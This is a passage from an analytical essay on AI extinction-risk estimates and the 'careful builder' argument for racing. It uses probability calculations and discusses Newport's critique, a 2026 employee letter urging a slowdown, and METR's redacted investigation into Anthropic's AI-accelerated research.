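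More generally, let q be the probability that the rival builds the system if the careful company stays out. Staying out then carries a risk of 20% × q. Going ahead carries a risk of 10%, as long as the rival gives up when the careful company succeeds, so it is safer only if q is greater than 1/2. The risk of staying out is 18% if q is 0.9, but 6% if q is 0.3.

Whether the careful company should go ahead depends on the ratio of the two risks and on q, the chance that the rival builds, not on the size of the percentages. If the careful company's risk were 0.1% and the rival's 0.2%, the company should still go ahead only if q were greater than 1/2. A higher p(doom) therefore doesn't strengthen the case for the careful company to build, but it does mean the world should be willing to give up more to stop both companies. Stopping both, rather than leaving the work to the careful one, removes ten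 percentage points of risk if the careful company's risk is 10%, but only a tenth of a point if it is 0.1%.

The assumption that the rival gives up is also doubtful. If both companies build the system, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, which is worse than the rival alone. Let s be the probability that the rival builds even though the careful company has done so. Going ahead is then safer only if

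q > 0.5 + 0.9s.

| Chance that the rival builds even if the careful company does | How likely the rival must be to build if the careful company stays out |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 50% |
| 25% | More than 72.5% |
| 50% | More than 95% |
| 56% or higher | Not even certainty is enough |

If there is an even chance that the rival will build the system either way, the careful company needs to be almost certain that somebody will build it if the company does not.

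A company could reply that its presence makes the rival safer, for example because it shares its methods or raises the standard that customers expect. If this cut the rival's risk from 20% to 5%, the total risk with both companies building would be 14.5%, and the careful company should go ahead if the rival was certain to build. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much safer the rival would become, which can't be determined from the probability of extinction from AI in general.

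Surveys of AI researchers do not supply the other figures either. The AI Impacts questions do not compare companies, so a median of 10% does not show that one developer would create half the risk of another. In practice, the company makes this comparison itself. If three companies each believe that their own system would create a 10% risk and the others' systems 20%, all three will conclude that they should build, and at least two of them must be wrong. Each company's decision to build also makes the others more confident that somebody will build the system anyway.

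Newport attacks this premise. Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* says that a slowdown would be good if it were possible, but suggests that the company cannot stop while the "least cautious" developers continue. Newport replies that another person's willingness to do wrong does not entitle anyone to do the same. He points to the American biotechnology industry of the 1990s, which asked Congress and international bodies to set limits on human cloning instead of rushing to clone humans before China could. His objection has some force even if the calculation favours the careful company, because the calculation counts only the total risk. Many people think it wrong to expose others to a 10% chance of death without their consent, even if somebody else would expose them to 20%.

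The last step of the argument also needs more support. Even if the careful company ought to build the system, a public authority could still decide when it was safe, as aviation regulators do for aircraft. The authority would have reason to consult the company for its technical knowledge, but the company's commercial interest is a reason not to let it decide alone.

### Who gives the figures and what they ask for

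There is strong evidence that AI companies did not create these figures to increase their own authority. Sandberg and Bostrom circulated their questionnaire in Oxford in 2008, seven years before OpenAI was founded. Foundations, not AI companies, paid for the AI Impacts surveys, which probably underrepresent people at frontier developers. This evidence does not settle whether the figures increase the companies' authority, because a company can quote an academic survey to support its own plans.

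People can also quote it against those plans. Aaron Scher cited the 10% median on TVW to argue against building superintelligent AI with present methods. Many people with the highest estimates want governments to halt the work or take control of it from the companies. They accept the first step of the careful-builder argument and reject its conclusion, usually because they think a halt is possible or that no builder is careful enough.

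Weiss-Blatt also suspects these campaigners' motives, writing that for some of them panic is the product and the source of their income. That may be a reason to examine their evidence closely, but it is different from the charge that they serve AI developers. A campaigner who raised money by demanding that Anthropic close, for example, would be unlikely to strengthen Anthropic's authority.

Some researchers who answer surveys about extinction worry more about companies than about AI systems themselves. One respondent to Field's survey wrote that the most pressing risk today was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". A person can hold that view and still assign a substantial probability to extinction.

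### Warning while building

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI progress would outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow that progress deliberately. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

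On 12 September Amodei went further and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The AI industry as a whole does not seem to regard fear as good for business, since Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, opposed the slowdown.

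Newport argues that only two explanations are possible for companies that warn of disaster. Either they believe what they say, in which case they must stop work at once and use all their resources to stop the others, or they don't, in which case they are exploiting the anxiety of millions of people. He calls both monstrous. A third possibility is that company leaders believe the warnings but also believe that stopping alone would leave the work to someone worse. This second belief may be mistaken or self-serving, but it can be sincere, and the letter describes this predicament.

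The letter is only modest evidence of sincerity, because signing it required little sacrifice. The signatories ask for tools to slow progress but do not commit any company to using them. A slowdown that applied to everybody might also suit companies already ahead. Suppose a sincere executive would have a 90% chance of signing such a letter, and a cynical one a 60% chance. A signature would then multiply the odds that an executive is sincere by only 1.5. Ordinary employees have less reason to sign to improve their company's image, and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that coordination was necessary "to survive". Jacob Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence about his own motives, since he left Anthropic before his shares vested.

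METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. One would expect this both from a company that wants a collective slowdown but will not slow down alone and from one that never meant its warnings seriously, so the contrast between Anthropic's words and conduct is weak evidence about its motives. Amodei's call came during METR's investigation and had not made his own company slow down by the time the investigation ended.

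### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

The same investigation provides the best evidence for the authority claim. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, though they were very unsure of this figure.

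Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from the report. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included the analysis of what might hold progress back. That matters for forecasts like Evan Hubinger's, because estimating how soon AI might build better AI requires knowing what could prevent it.

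Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR. He may well be right, but his defence fits the pattern that critics of the companies' authority describe. The company cites the danger as a reason to withhold evidence about it, and decides how much to withhold while profiting from the secrecy. An outside body with full access could judge whether each redaction was necessary without publishing the details.

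The missing evidence matters more because the companies' findings differ. In the same month, OpenAI published its own research on how much AI speeds up its work. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, and that it had released richer data. Anthropic may have accelerated more, or the measurements may differ in ways that can't be identified without the redacted material.

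Insiders do seem to have known something that outsiders did not. Zvi writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and people at the companies had been saying for some time that what they could see alarmed them. This favours listening to developers and supports the premise that the builders understand the danger best. But their private knowledge is also a problem, because outsiders could not tell whether the alarm was based on good evidence or rumour until somebody from outside had looked.

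AI companies still choose which outsiders can evaluate their systems. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The evaluators may publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic has compared them with bank examiners, but it granted this access voluntarily, whereas banks do not choose their examiners. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. One co-author of the November report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy so that staff in that position must withdraw. In May, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees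 of AI companies.

METR depends on Anthropic for access but has publicly criticised the company several times. The arrangement is still weak, because nothing obliges Anthropic to give its critics access. In 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that Google had released a model weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI had released one without a system card.

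All of this supports the claim that AI developers have unusual authority over what the public can know about the danger. It does not show that estimates of the probability of extinction gave them that authority, because they would control their own data even if nobody had published such estimates.

It is an open question whether the estimates make the public more willing to leave decisions to the companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow the technology's development but not stop it. These results do not suggest deference to companies that are speeding up, but people who want slower development might still trust a company to manage it. Researchers could test the effect by randomly assigning people to see a 10% estimate attributed to a scientist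 at an AI company, the same estimate attributed to a survey of academics, or no estimate, and then asking who should decide whether a dangerous model may be released. If the authority claim is right, people who see the company scientist's estimate will leave more of the decision to the companies. But they might instead want the companies to have less say, because the companies' own scientists are afraid of what they are building.
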